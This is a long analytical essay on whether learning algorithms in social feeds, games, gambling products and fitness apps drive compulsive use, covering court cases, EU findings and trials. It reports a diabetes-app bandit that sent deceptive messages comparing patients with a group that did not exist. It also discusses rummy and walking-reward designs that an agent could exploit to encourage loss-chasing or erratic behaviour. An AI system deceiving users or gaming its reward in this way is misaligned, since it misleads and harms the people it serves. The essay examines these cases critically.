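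The idea is plausible, but this test of it is weak. The same equation trained the simulator and measured the result, so a mistake in it would affect both. No person watched the reordered videos. An earlier peak could also mean that the feed had become less enjoyable, for example because it interrupted the guitarist's lessons with clips about cars. Variety also does not always reduce use. In the live news trial by Zheng and colleagues, the version that led to the most varied reading also had the highest click rate.

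The simulator could also help a company increase use. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could identify when adults are about to tire of similar content and schedule videos to keep them coming back without burning out.

### Asking the people behind the logs

Viewing logs would be more useful if researchers knew what viewers had intended. One way to find out is data donation. People request their viewing history from a company, as European law entitles them to do, and give it to researchers along with answers to a survey.

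Suppose a TikTok user says each evening that she plans to watch for ten minutes, but her viewing history shows an average of 45. Her answers and history together would be better evidence of unwanted use than either alone. If the history also showed two weeks without the app, followed by long sessions every night, researchers could ask whether she had tried to quit or had just been on holiday.

Donated histories may not represent typical users, because people who volunteer them may be unusually worried about their own app use or unusually relaxed about privacy. The histories also record only what happened with the feed each person had, so researchers would still need to compare learned recommendations with another way of choosing videos to estimate their effect.

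### What company documents reveal

Companies can combine surveys with complete logs without needing donated data. Some of their internal research came up at a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, in a case that a woman known as K.G.M. brought against Meta and YouTube. DT Next reports that her lawyer, Mark Lanier, cited a Meta study called Project Myst. It allegedly found that children who had experienced "adverse effects" were the most likely to become addicted to Instagram, and that their parents were powerless to stop it.

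On that description, the study suggests that Meta had reason to believe some children were at particular risk. The cause of the risk is less clear. Problems at home or school may have caused the adverse effects and also led the children to use Instagram heavily. If Instagram itself caused the effects, the study would be stronger evidence against the app, though still not against its algorithm in particular. This is also a lawyer's account of the study, which is much weaker evidence than the study's methods and figures would be.

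Other documents contain opinions rather than measurements. A YouTube memo reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal, and an Instagram employee wrote that the company's staff were "basically pushers". These remarks may matter to a jury deciding whether a company knew about a problem, but employees, like other people, can use the word "addiction" loosely.

Witnesses have given conflicting testimony about what Meta was trying to achieve. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the Los Angeles court that he was not trying to maximise the time people spend each month. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in a later trial that the company focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Records of the ranking objective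 and of Meta's own randomised tests would be better evidence than either man's account.

### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a day. On 25 March 2026, the jury held both companies liable for harming her. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports three main findings:

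- Meta and YouTube were negligent in how they designed and operated their platforms, and this harmed K.G.M.
- They knew that their platforms could harm minors but did not adequately warn users.
- They acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which was the basis for punitive damages.

The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

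According to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*, the defence questioned whether social media addiction is a scientifically valid idea and attributed K.G.M.'s difficulties to alleged abuse by her parents. YouTube's lawyer said that her medical records did not mention an addiction to YouTube. After the verdict, Meta said that teen mental health could not be linked to a single app, and Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

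Meta and Google both said they would appeal. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

The verdict concerns one person, and the jury did not have to work out how many users suffer similar harm or how much each feature contributed to hers. K.G.M. described getting a rush from likes and notifications, and her lawyers also criticised infinite scroll. Likes come from other people, infinite scroll works without a learning algorithm, and notifications can follow fixed rules. Jurors could therefore have found in her favour even if they thought learned recommendations had played no part.

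Her lawyers also had a legal reason to emphasise such features. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The judge told the jury to treat the way an app delivers content separately from the content itself. That separation is easier to make for infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts contain, than for a recommendation algorithm, which delivers content by selecting it. Lawyers who say little about the algorithm may simply think it makes for a riskier case.

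K.G.M.'s case was one of more than 20 planned test cases, so other juries may examine recommendations more closely. A New Mexico verdict the day before hers ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case concerned child exploitation, not compulsive use.

### A trial that ended in a settlement

A larger trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, that August. Attorneys general from 29 states had sued Meta, accusing it of intentionally designing addictive systems despite knowing the risks (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). On 26 August, about a week after opening arguments, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly one month of its 2025 revenue, and to change its apps.

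The proposed settlement covers claims by 47 states. Because it ended the trial early, the jury never decided whether Meta's products are addictive. According to Ortutay, Meta agreed to:

- set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, and introduce pauses;
- stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays;
- check ages more reliably and give parents better controls;
- limit features that encourage social comparison, such as like counts;
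- restrict harmful material, including posts about eating disorders and self-harm.

Some evidence suggests that these changes will reduce use. Optional limits cut adults' use by 16% in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and Lindström and colleagues found that people posted faster when they received more likes. But none of the changes alters what the ranking algorithm is rewarded for. Content controls restrict what it can show, but the algorithm can still learn which of the remaining posts keep a teenager watching until she reaches the cap.

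The settlement's effects will also be hard to interpret. If teenagers use Instagram less afterwards, the caps, the missing notifications or the hidden likes could each be responsible. A cap reduces time on the app but doesn't necessarily make it easier to stop. Meta's usage figures would show an improvement even if a teenager spent the rest of the evening on another app, or waiting for midnight to start again.

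### The European Commission's cases

European regulators have examined recommendation algorithms more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against them, can therefore find a company in breach for failing to deal with a risk, and it does not have to prove that the company's app made any particular person ill.

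In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. It was concerned that infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night (IBTimes UK, *Brussels Moves to Force Meta and TikTok to Redesign 'Addictive' Apps*). Night-time use is more informative about compulsive use than a daily total because few teenagers plan to stay up late watching videos on a school night, though some may be awake for other reasons.

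The Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook in July. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as the features of concern. The Commission suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introducing effective breaks and making recommendations less focused on engagement.

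The Commission also found Meta's existing protections ineffective, because teenagers can easily dismiss the time reminders and the parental controls take time and technical skill. Meta disagreed and said that parents can block Instagram at night and limit teenagers to 15 minutes a day. *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) also cites a report by university researchers, which found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people didn't work or were too hard to find.

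In November, the European Commission made a further finding against TikTok, over the algorithm behind its "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user shows interest in a type of video and the feed recommends more like it. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Commission had never before treated engagement-based recommendation as a breach of the law.

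The main harm alleged in November, however, was repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, rather than compulsive use. The Commission thinks this exposure can worsen anxiety and eating disorders. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, a girl could watch for twenty minutes a day, stop without difficulty and still be worse off because every video was about losing weight. The Commission has linked recommendations on their own to the harm from repeated exposure, and has linked compulsive use to recommendations combined with other features.

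TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports. The company also said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

These findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In September, a spokesperson said neither Meta nor TikTok had offered commitments that would allow the Commission to close its cases (Eunews, 2026). The addiction case against Meta was still open when the company settled a separate dispute about reporting illegal content (DPA, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

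### When watching outweighs "not interested"

Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's view, in its November findings, that TikTok's algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' stated wish to see less of something. The "not interested" button may therefore have little effect.

Pressing "not interested" can lower a video's score without changing which video ranks first. Suppose a feed scores each video by the user's predicted watch time in seconds, minus 10 for each time she has recently pressed the button on that topic. Her predicted watch time is 45 seconds for a weight-loss video and 15 for a gardening video. After she presses the button twice on weight loss, that video still ranks higher, by 25 to 15. She would have to press it four times before the gardening video ranked first, so if she stopped after two, she would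 reasonably conclude that the button didn't work.

One of the Commission's suggested remedies is to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. That would help people who can't look away from upsetting videos but never press "like" on them, but it would also give the agent much less to learn from. The woman on the bus produced sixty watch times in half an hour and might have liked only two of the clips. Her feed would probably adapt to her more slowly, and the guitarist's feed might take longer to show him lessons. A feed trained on likes also wouldn't necessarily be easier to put down, because people can like videos they later regret staying up to watch.

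The Act also requires TikTok to offer a feed without personalisation, but a Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of users choose it, according to Infobae. That could mean nearly everyone prefers the personalised feed, or that few people know about the alternative or bother to change a setting. Meta's figures on hidden like counts suggest defaults can make a large difference. TikTok could learn more by randomly assigning new users to start on one feed or the other and making it equally easy to switch.

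## Games and gambling products that adapt to the player

A game can change the activity itself, whereas a feed selects from clips that other people have made. The game can make a level easier, match the player with a weaker opponent or offer a prize for playing again the next day. Players also often pay directly, so the company knows how much each one spends.

### Easier boards for players about to quit

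Electronic Arts (EA) tested adaptive difficulty in a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players line up pieces of the same colour. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, describe a system that picks the starting board for each round. From past play, it estimates how likely players are to quit after winning or losing each attempt at each level. Quitting means not playing for seven days. The system then picks the board that maximises the total number of rounds it expects the player to play:

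Expected rounds = 1 + w × (1 − q₁) × R₁ + (1 − w) × (1 − q₂) × R₂

Here w is the chance of winning on that board, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of further rounds the system predicts for a player who stays after a win and after a loss.

Suppose a player who doesn't quit will play 30 more rounds after a win and 32 after a loss, since a loss means she still has to beat the current level. On her first attempt, she has a 2% chance of quitting after a win and a 3% chance after a loss. Her expected number of further rounds is then 29.4 after a win and 31.0 after a loss, so the system gives her a hard board. If ten failures raise her chance of quitting after another loss to 12%, the expected number after a loss falls to 28.2, and she gets an easy board. The formula therefore helps stuck players but also slows down players who are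 unlikely to quit. Xue and colleagues chose to maximise rounds partly to stop the system from rushing players to the end of the game.

The system chose from the game's 100 starting boards. On one level, players won 75% of rounds from the easiest board and 15% from the hardest. The researchers hid the choice from players because visible help would spoil the sense of accomplishment.

EA ran the system live for about six months, while a control group got random boards. Rounds played per day rose by 4.4–7.9% and playing time by 4.4–9.0%, depending on the phase of the trial and the type of phone. Revenue from purchases did not change significantly, perhaps because the players the system retained were unlikely to spend anyway. This is good evidence that learned difficulty increases play, but the totals don't show whether individual players played for longer or fewer of them left. Fewer players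 leaving would not suggest compulsive play, because someone who would have quit over one frustrating level evidently had little trouble stopping.

### Timing a win to keep a player

EA researchers also applied the idea to matches between two players. Most games pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that fair matches are the most enjoyable. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing the pairs that minimise the expected number of players who quit. In one EA game, 5.1% of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, compared with 3.7% after three wins in a row and about 2.6% after two losses and then a win.

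In an invented example of the method, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben each have a 90% chance of beating Cara or Dev. Ana and Ben are evenly matched, as are Cara and Dev, so each player has a 50% chance in those pairings. Ana has just lost three matches, so she has a 25% chance of quitting if she loses again and 5% if she wins. The others have a 7% chance of quitting after a loss and 5% after a win.

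| Player | Chance of winning, equal pairs | Chance of quitting, equal pairs | Chance of winning, unequal pairs | Chance of quitting, unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 15% | 90% | 7% |
| Ben | 50% | 6% | 90% | 5.2% |
| Cara | 50% | 6% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Dev | 50% | 6% | 10% | 6.8% |

Pairing by skill loses 33 players for every 100 such groups, while pairing Ana with Cara and Ben with Dev loses about 26. The system therefore picks the unequal pairs, which makes Ana likely to win just when another loss might make her quit. Cara and Dev will probably lose, but they can take a loss without quitting. If Cara keeps losing, her risk of quitting will rise, and the system will start to favour pairing her with someone she can beat.

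Chen and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, it kept 0.3–1.1% more of them playing than skill-based matching did. With 100 waiting, it kept about 1% fewer. The researchers calculate that an average gain of 0.7% per match would grow to 15% over twenty matches, but almost half the simulated players stopped after each match, so few would play twenty. The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so it could not reveal errors in the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues note that a company could use the method to maximise spending instead.

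Tests with real players suggest that fair matches keep people playing. In early 2024, Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* shooting games, reduced the weight given to skill in matchmaking for half of the players of one game. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*, return rates fell for 90% of players. Activision (2024) says that badly outmatched players leave matches early or stop playing against others. *CUPID* (2024) describes a live test in a team battle game, where a system that made matches more balanced also led people to play more.

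Retention alone cannot show that players preferred the fairer matches, and Activision was defending its own system. But Game Developer reports that players also said they had less fun when the company protected only the weakest quarter of players from unequal matches. What players said is better evidence than retention that skill-based matching serves them, because it doesn't depend on playing time.

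### An easier game that earned more

Free-to-play games make money from advertisements and optional purchases, so making a game easier could reduce sales of items that help people win. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 330,000 players of a mobile puzzle game. All had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. Some got easier boards, with more matching pieces next to each other, and the less they had played in the past week, the easier their boards became. The rest got ordinary boards.

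On the first day, the easier boards raised the chance of winning a round from 37% to 51%. Over 30 days, players with easier boards each played about ten more rounds (roughly 20% more). Each also brought in an estimated 7 or 8 cents more, about four-fifths of it from purchases. The estimate uses typical industry prices for advertisements.

The extra purchases came partly from the game's "gates". Every 20 levels from level 40, players must wait five days or pay about $1 to continue. Players with easier boards bought less help per round but were more likely to pay at a gate. The five-day wait is a natural stopping point, but players who are enjoying their progress can pay to skip it.

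The company eased the boards by a fixed rule, so the trial shows that a game can raise use without a learning agent. An agent could make the effect larger by learning whom to target, because the easier boards raised revenue more than twice as much among players who had spent money before level 20 as they did on average.

The rule also did not distinguish bored players from those who were cutting down on purpose, so the game became easier for both. Ascarza and colleagues did not measure whether players regretted the extra rounds. The trial included only people who had recently played little, so it provides little evidence about those who play for hours every day.

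### The case for adapting to the player

Most players would probably welcome some adjustment when a game is frustratingly hard or so easy that it is dull. In the trial, players who had been stuck on a level for longer increased their play more than others did, but their spending mostly did not rise more than other players' spending. For them, the easier boards may simply have fixed an annoying part of a game they liked. EA's designers also used the system's recommendations to find levels that were too hard for most people and make them easier for everyone.

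However, players might object to the secrecy. Someone who wins after 25 attempts may believe she has improved when the game actually gave her an easy board. In Burr and colleagues' terms, the hidden help would be deception if it misled her about her chance of winning the next round. An optional easy mode would avoid this problem but make the victory feel less earned.

Adjusting what a game sells is harder to defend than adjusting its difficulty. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests adapting difficulty to make players feel competent. For players who rarely visit the shop, it suggests pop-ups and incentives, and advises developers to "create monetization need and desire". Personalising prices may add little profit beyond what the best single price earns. In simulations based on one mobile game, Pape, Helmers and colleagues found that the best single price would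 raise profit by 340% compared with the developer's existing prices, while charging each player the most they would pay would raise it by 347%. In both cases, the extra profit would come mostly at the players' expense.

### Paying for a random reward

Many games sell loot boxes, which contain a random item. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 2% chance of containing the sword that a player wants. He will need to buy 50 boxes on average, for $100. But about 13% of players who spend $200 on 100 boxes will still not have the sword. Loot boxes are unpredictable even without a learning agent, as refreshing a feed is, but each box costs money.

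Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on scales of problem gambling. Loot boxes may encourage gambling problems, or people with such problems may be drawn to loot boxes. Either explanation could hold in a game with no learning agent. An agent would contribute if it learned when to offer a box, to whom and at what price. A company could measure the agent's effect by keeping the boxes and their odds the same and randomly assigning players to learned or fixed offers.

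Heavy spending is also distinct from gaming disorder, which depends on impaired control over playing. One player can lose control over how much they play without spending any money, and another can spend more than they can afford on loot boxes while playing only ten minutes a day.

### Cash challenges in online rummy

*FAST-Q* (Agrawal and Pareek, 2025) describes a learning agent built at the Indian company Games24x7 for online rummy. Players pay to join a table and can lose their money, though the company calls rummy a game of skill. The agent sets each player a challenge with a number of games to play, a target score and a cash prize. Its inputs include the entry fees a player pays, how much she has lost and whether she keeps playing with bad cards.

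The agent uses reinforcement learning, and its reward has three parts: time on the platform during the challenge, how soon the player returns after seeing the challenge, and how soon she returns after completing it. For the second part, the agent gets 0.83 points if the player returns after one day and 0.5 if she returns after three. Agrawal and Pareek report about 2% more time on the platform and 10% lower costs than with other recent learning methods.

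A quick return can be a warning sign in gambling, because returning to win back lost money, known as chasing losses, is a standard symptom of gambling disorder. The researchers note that losses put some players off but make others keen to chase wins, and that the wrong intervention can encourage overspending. None of the three parts of the reward distinguishes a player who is chasing losses from one who is enjoying herself. The paper doesn't show that the agent harmed anyone, but an agent with this reward could learn to encourage chasing.

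It is also uncertain how much personalised challenges increase play. Before building the agent, the company compared two simpler ways of personalising challenges with offering no challenges, and none of the three consistently did best. The reported gains are relative to other learning methods, so they do not show how much more people played than they would have without challenges.

Fantasy sports companies similarly personalise which contests they recommend. Players pay to enter contests with teams they assemble from real athletes, and the prizes come from the pooled fees. *Personalized Contest Recommendation in Fantasy Sports* (2025) describes a system that recommends contests to millions of players on one platform. In online experiments, the system raised engagement and other business measures more than the alternatives did. Better recommendations could save players from searching through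 unsuitable contests, or lead them to enter more contests than they had planned. A platform could partly distinguish these effects by letting players set a monthly budget and checking how often they exceeded it.

### Finding players at risk

The same records can help a company protect players. *CognitionNet* (2025) describes a model that identifies styles of play in online rummy from players' decisions and learns to predict engagement. The paper's stated aims include protecting players and preventing "over-indulgence". Agrawal and Pareek list the behaviours the model identifies among their agent's inputs, so a model intended partly to protect players also helps to choose challenges that bring them back. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026), a survey of protective uses, likewise draws on research into recommender systems and digital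 nudges as well as models of gambling disorder.

Gambling disorder is difficult to detect because few players have it. For example, an operator might have 10,000 customers, 100 of whom have the disorder. If its model flags 80 of them and 5% of the others, which is 495 people, only 14% of the flagged customers have the disorder. Closing all 575 accounts would be heavy-handed, but the operator could stop sending these customers bonuses and reminders, which would do little harm to those without the disorder. The operator would bear most of the cost, because customers who gamble heavily and return quickly are often its most profitable.

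To train such a model, operators also need examples of people with a gambling problem. They could use customers who have asked to be barred, but many people who lose control never ask. A model trained on those customers might miss people who are still trying to win their money back.

### How to test for compulsion

Game companies could test whether adaptation makes play more compulsive by adding a few survey questions to the trials they already run. They could randomly assign new players to difficulty set by a learning agent, a fixed rule that makes the game easier after several losses, or ordinary difficulty. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of learning. Each month, the company would ask players how much time and money they wanted to spend on the game and compare their answers with the amounts in its logs.

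As with feeds, players trying to cut down would be the most informative group to study. If they broke their own limits more often with learned difficulty than with the fixed rule, and kept returning after trying to stop, that would be strong evidence that the learning made the game harder to quit. The case for adaptive difficulty would be much stronger if they kept to their limits equally well and enjoyed the game more. The company would need to report results separately for the heaviest players and spenders, since only about 4% of the puzzle players in the trial by Ascarza and colleagues ever paid.

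## Fitness trackers and other apps built around a user's goal

Unlike a feed, a fitness tracker measures what the user is trying to do. If a woman wants to walk more, the tracker counts her steps, and engineers can reward a learning agent when the count rises. Burr and colleagues include trackers in their analysis, and the rewarded action on these devices can be exercise instead of a click. If the choice of feedback determines whether a learning agent helps people, agents rewarded for steps should serve their users well.

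### Daily messages for patients with diabetes

Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, recruited 27 people with type 2 diabetes who did no regular exercise. Each patient agreed on an exercise target with a doctor, and a phone app recorded walks of ten minutes or more for up to 26 weeks. Seven patients received the same reminder once a week. For the other 20, the system chose each day between sending nothing and sending one of three messages. The first said the patient needed to exercise to reach her goals, the second praised her progress towards her weekly target, and the third praised her and said she was exercising more than the average person in her group.

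Fixed rules picked the messages for the first three months, and then a bandit algorithm took over. Each morning it used a patient's age, sex, recent walking and past messages to predict how she would respond to each option. Its reward was the number of minutes she walked the next day divided by the number she had walked that day.

Walking increased over time under the learning algorithm and decreased slightly under the fixed rules and in the control group. The increase was small, about one extra minute a day after three months if the units in the paper's table are right. The control group was tiny and heard from the researchers less often, so comparing the algorithm with it mixes the effect of learning with the effect of daily contact. Comparing the algorithm with the fixed rules avoids that problem, but the algorithm always ran after the fixed rules, when the season and the patients' routines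 may have changed. Blood sugar improved more in the group with daily messages, although doctors could change any patient's medicine or diet.

The most effective message compared patients with a group that did not exist. Yom-Tov and colleagues wanted the algorithm to be able to try every option, so, as they acknowledge, messages did not necessarily reflect reality. Under Burr and colleagues' definitions, telling a patient that she is ahead of an imaginary group is deception, even though it may have led her to do what she and her doctor wanted. An agent can therefore send deceptive messages even when its reward matches the user's goal. The simplest protection is to give the agent only true messages to choose from.

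The reward is also flawed because an agent that planned further ahead would earn more by making a patient's exercise erratic. A patient who walks for 25 minutes every day earns the agent 1 point a day. One who alternates between 10 and 40 minutes walks just as much in total, but earns it 4 points one day and 0.25 the next, an average of about 2.1. The algorithm in this trial could not exploit this, because it considered only the next day and could not change what the patient had already walked.

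### HeartSteps and the next half hour

HeartSteps is a research app that suggests short walks during the day. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) counts four trials of it since 2015. All four are micro-randomised, meaning that chance decides whether a person gets a suggestion at each of many moments, instead of assigning them to one group for the whole trial. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the first trial followed 37 adults for 42 days and made up to five of these decisions a day for each person, at times the users had picked. The app sent nothing to people who were already walking. Each person could contribute up to 210 decisions, which lets researchers learn a lot from a small group.

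The first trial sent suggestions with fixed probabilities. In later versions, a reinforcement learning algorithm sets the probability based on the time of day, the weather, and the person's recent activity and past responses. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for eight people. In the half hour after each decision about whether to send a suggestion, they took an average of 413 steps, compared with 288 at the same times during a first week without suggestions. Seven of the eight walked more and one walked less.

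That pilot had no control group, so the extra 125 steps could have come from other parts of the app or from the excitement of joining a study. People may also have taken a walk they had planned for later in the day, which would raise the half-hour count without adding to the daily total. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a year-long trial, long enough to see whether people start to ignore the suggestions. But the trial has only one group, so it can't show whether learned timing works better than a fixed schedule.

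### Google's trial with Fitbit users

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, made that comparison. They randomly assigned 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no prompts. The other three got one prompt a day from the same bank of 155 messages, and differed only in how the system picked the message and the time:

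- at random;
- by a fixed rule based on a survey about what kept the person from exercising;
- by a bandit algorithm rewarded for steps.

The algorithm chose among six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and between morning and afternoon delivery. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to her usual number before the study.

| Learned prompts compared with | Extra steps a day, first month | Extra steps a day, second month |
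|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 |
| Survey-based prompts | 238 | 135 |

All three first-month differences were statistically significant. In the second month, only the difference from no prompts was significant, and the researchers had not chosen it as one of their four main comparisons, none of which reached significance. The trial is therefore good evidence that learning from steps raised walking for a month, but weaker evidence that the benefit lasted. An extra 200 to 300 steps a day is only two or three minutes of walking, but Lee and colleagues argue that this could matter for public health if many inactive people kept it up.

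The survey-based prompts did no better than random ones. Some assumed that people had stairs or pavements nearby, and users disliked that theme most. Since the messages came from the same bank, the learned prompts' lead in the first month is hard to explain except by learning from feedback, an effect that few studies of feeds or games isolate so clearly.

The researchers analysed only 57% of the people they enrolled, leaving out those who already walked more than 8,000 steps a day and those with too little step data. They kept 55% of the group without prompts and 59% of the group with learned prompts, so people who stayed active may have been slightly more likely to be analysed in one group than in the other. About 86% of those analysed were women.

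Members of the control group received no prompts, yet in the first month they averaged about 430 more steps a day than participants had averaged before the study. In a trial with no control group, like the HeartSteps pilot, researchers comparing steps before and after might have attributed that rise to the messages.

Participants' opinions are harder to interpret, partly because only 28% answered the exit survey. Among respondents, 78% of those with learned prompts said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family starting to exercise, but so did 49% of the control group, who had never received any. The trial did not measure injuries, missed rest days or distress, so it can't show whether the prompts made anyone's exercise compulsive.

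### When opening the app becomes the reward

Engineers can reward a health app's agent for getting people to open the app instead of for their steps. The app records both, and the signal that someone opened it arrives within minutes. Yan's *Push Notifications* describes tests by JOOL Health, an app for changing habits, whose notifications aimed to get people to open it and report on things like their sleep and energy. General tips led to more use of the app than personal insights did, although the most active users preferred the insights. An agent rewarded for openings would learn to send most people the tips, even if the insights did more for their sleep.

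How often a user opens an app can be a poor measure of whether they are pursuing their goal. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) includes records for one participant who viewed the app on about 3% of recorded occasions but wore a Fitbit on 88%. An agent rewarded for views would earn little reward from this participant, and might send more and more reminders to someone who was already pursuing the goal.

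Duolingo, a language-learning app, rewards its reminders for something between opening the app and learning the language. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, describe how it chooses them. With the details that the company gives in Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm removes reminders that don't apply to the learner that day. Some make sense only on Mondays, for example.
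2. It scores each remaining reminder by how often it has led to a completed lesson, compared with other reminders sent to similar learners.
3. It lowers the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently. This penalty fades with time, because a message regains some of its novelty.
4. It sends a reminder, usually one with a high score, and counts a completed lesson as its reward.

An invented example shows why the algorithm compares similar learners. Among learners who have practised every day for a year, 81% complete a lesson after a reminder about their record and 80% after any other reminder. Among beginners, 12% complete a lesson after a reminder about their chosen language and 8% after any other reminder. The reminder about the learner's record has a higher completion rate, but it raises completion by only one percentage point, while the reminder about the chosen language raises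 it by four.

Suppose a beginner has two reminders left, worth four and three points when new. Each loses two points just after she sees it, and this penalty halves every five days. If she saw the stronger one today, its score drops to two, so the app sends the other one tomorrow. The day after that, the stronger one has recovered to about 2.5 points while the other has only about 1.3, so the stronger one has the higher score again.

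Duolingo used about 200 million reminders to design the system. Yancey and Settles report that it raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with what they call a strong baseline. But the algorithm compares reminders only with each other, so its scores don't show whether a learner would have practised without one. Instagram's later notification system tried to estimate what users would do without a notification.

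Completed lessons are closer to the user's goal than app opens, and regular practice helps people learn, but a learner can complete an easy lesson without learning much. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* reports that Duolingo often found trade-offs between how much people learned and how engaged they were. Partly to balance the two better, Duolingo built a separate system that estimates each learner's ability and the difficulty of each exercise. A reminder algorithm rewarded for completed lessons can't balance them, because it gets the same reward for an easy lesson as for a useful one.

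### How streaks work

A streak counts the days in a row that a user has practised, and it normally resets to zero if she misses one. The risk of losing the count makes even a small lesson feel important. On day 3 she risks losing a count of 2, and on day 300 a count of 299, even though an extra day of practice teaches her no more than it did at the start.

Streaks can help people stick to a goal, but keeping the streak can also replace the goal. Someone with a long streak may rush through the easiest lesson just before midnight to keep it going, and learn very little. Gadget Hacks mentions a small university survey in which even committed Duolingo learners doubted that a long streak reflects ability. It also cites Duolingo's figure that people who share a streak with a friend are 22% more likely to complete their daily lesson. That is a correlation, and keen learners are probably more likely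 to set up a shared streak.

In June 2026, Duolingo let people restore a lost streak of 30 days or more by completing three lessons in one sitting. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Duolingo is restoring lost streaks for a limited time*, tens of thousands of people had asked for their streaks back on social media over the previous year. Their requests show that people care about their streaks, but not that they are unable to stop using the app. Stronger evidence of compulsion would be someone who wanted to drop the language but kept doing lessons to protect her streak. Streaks are counted by a fixed rule that needs no learning agent, though an agent can learn when a reminder about a streak works best.

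### When counting replaces the goal

Even an accurate count of the right activity can change how people feel about it. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) gave 105 students ten minutes to colour in simple shapes, and half of them saw a counter of the shapes they had finished. The students with the counter coloured 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for those without it, but they used fewer colours, and independent raters judged their drawings less creative. The students with the counter also rated the activity as less enjoyable, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

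Etkin found the same pattern with walking. Coglode's *Measurement Paradox* summarises an experiment in which 95 students wore a pedometer for a day, with the control group's sealed shut. Those who could see their steps walked more and enjoyed it less, even if they had chosen to wear the device. Ghose reported for Live Science on a later reading experiment with 236 people. In two extra minutes after the counting stopped, those who had seen their page counts read less than the others.

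Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. Consistent with this, counting did not have the same effect on people who already saw the reading as work. The experiments were short, and the participants had no target to meet. Someone who walks because her doctor told her to may lose little enjoyment from a counter and gain a useful reminder. The results also don't suggest addiction, since people did less once the counter was gone.

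A runner who exercises compulsively might go out every evening with a stress fracture because she can't bear to miss her step target. Her tracker would show a perfect month. An agent rewarded for steps would learn that whatever it sent her had worked, and its reward would not distinguish her from a healthy runner who enjoyed every outing.

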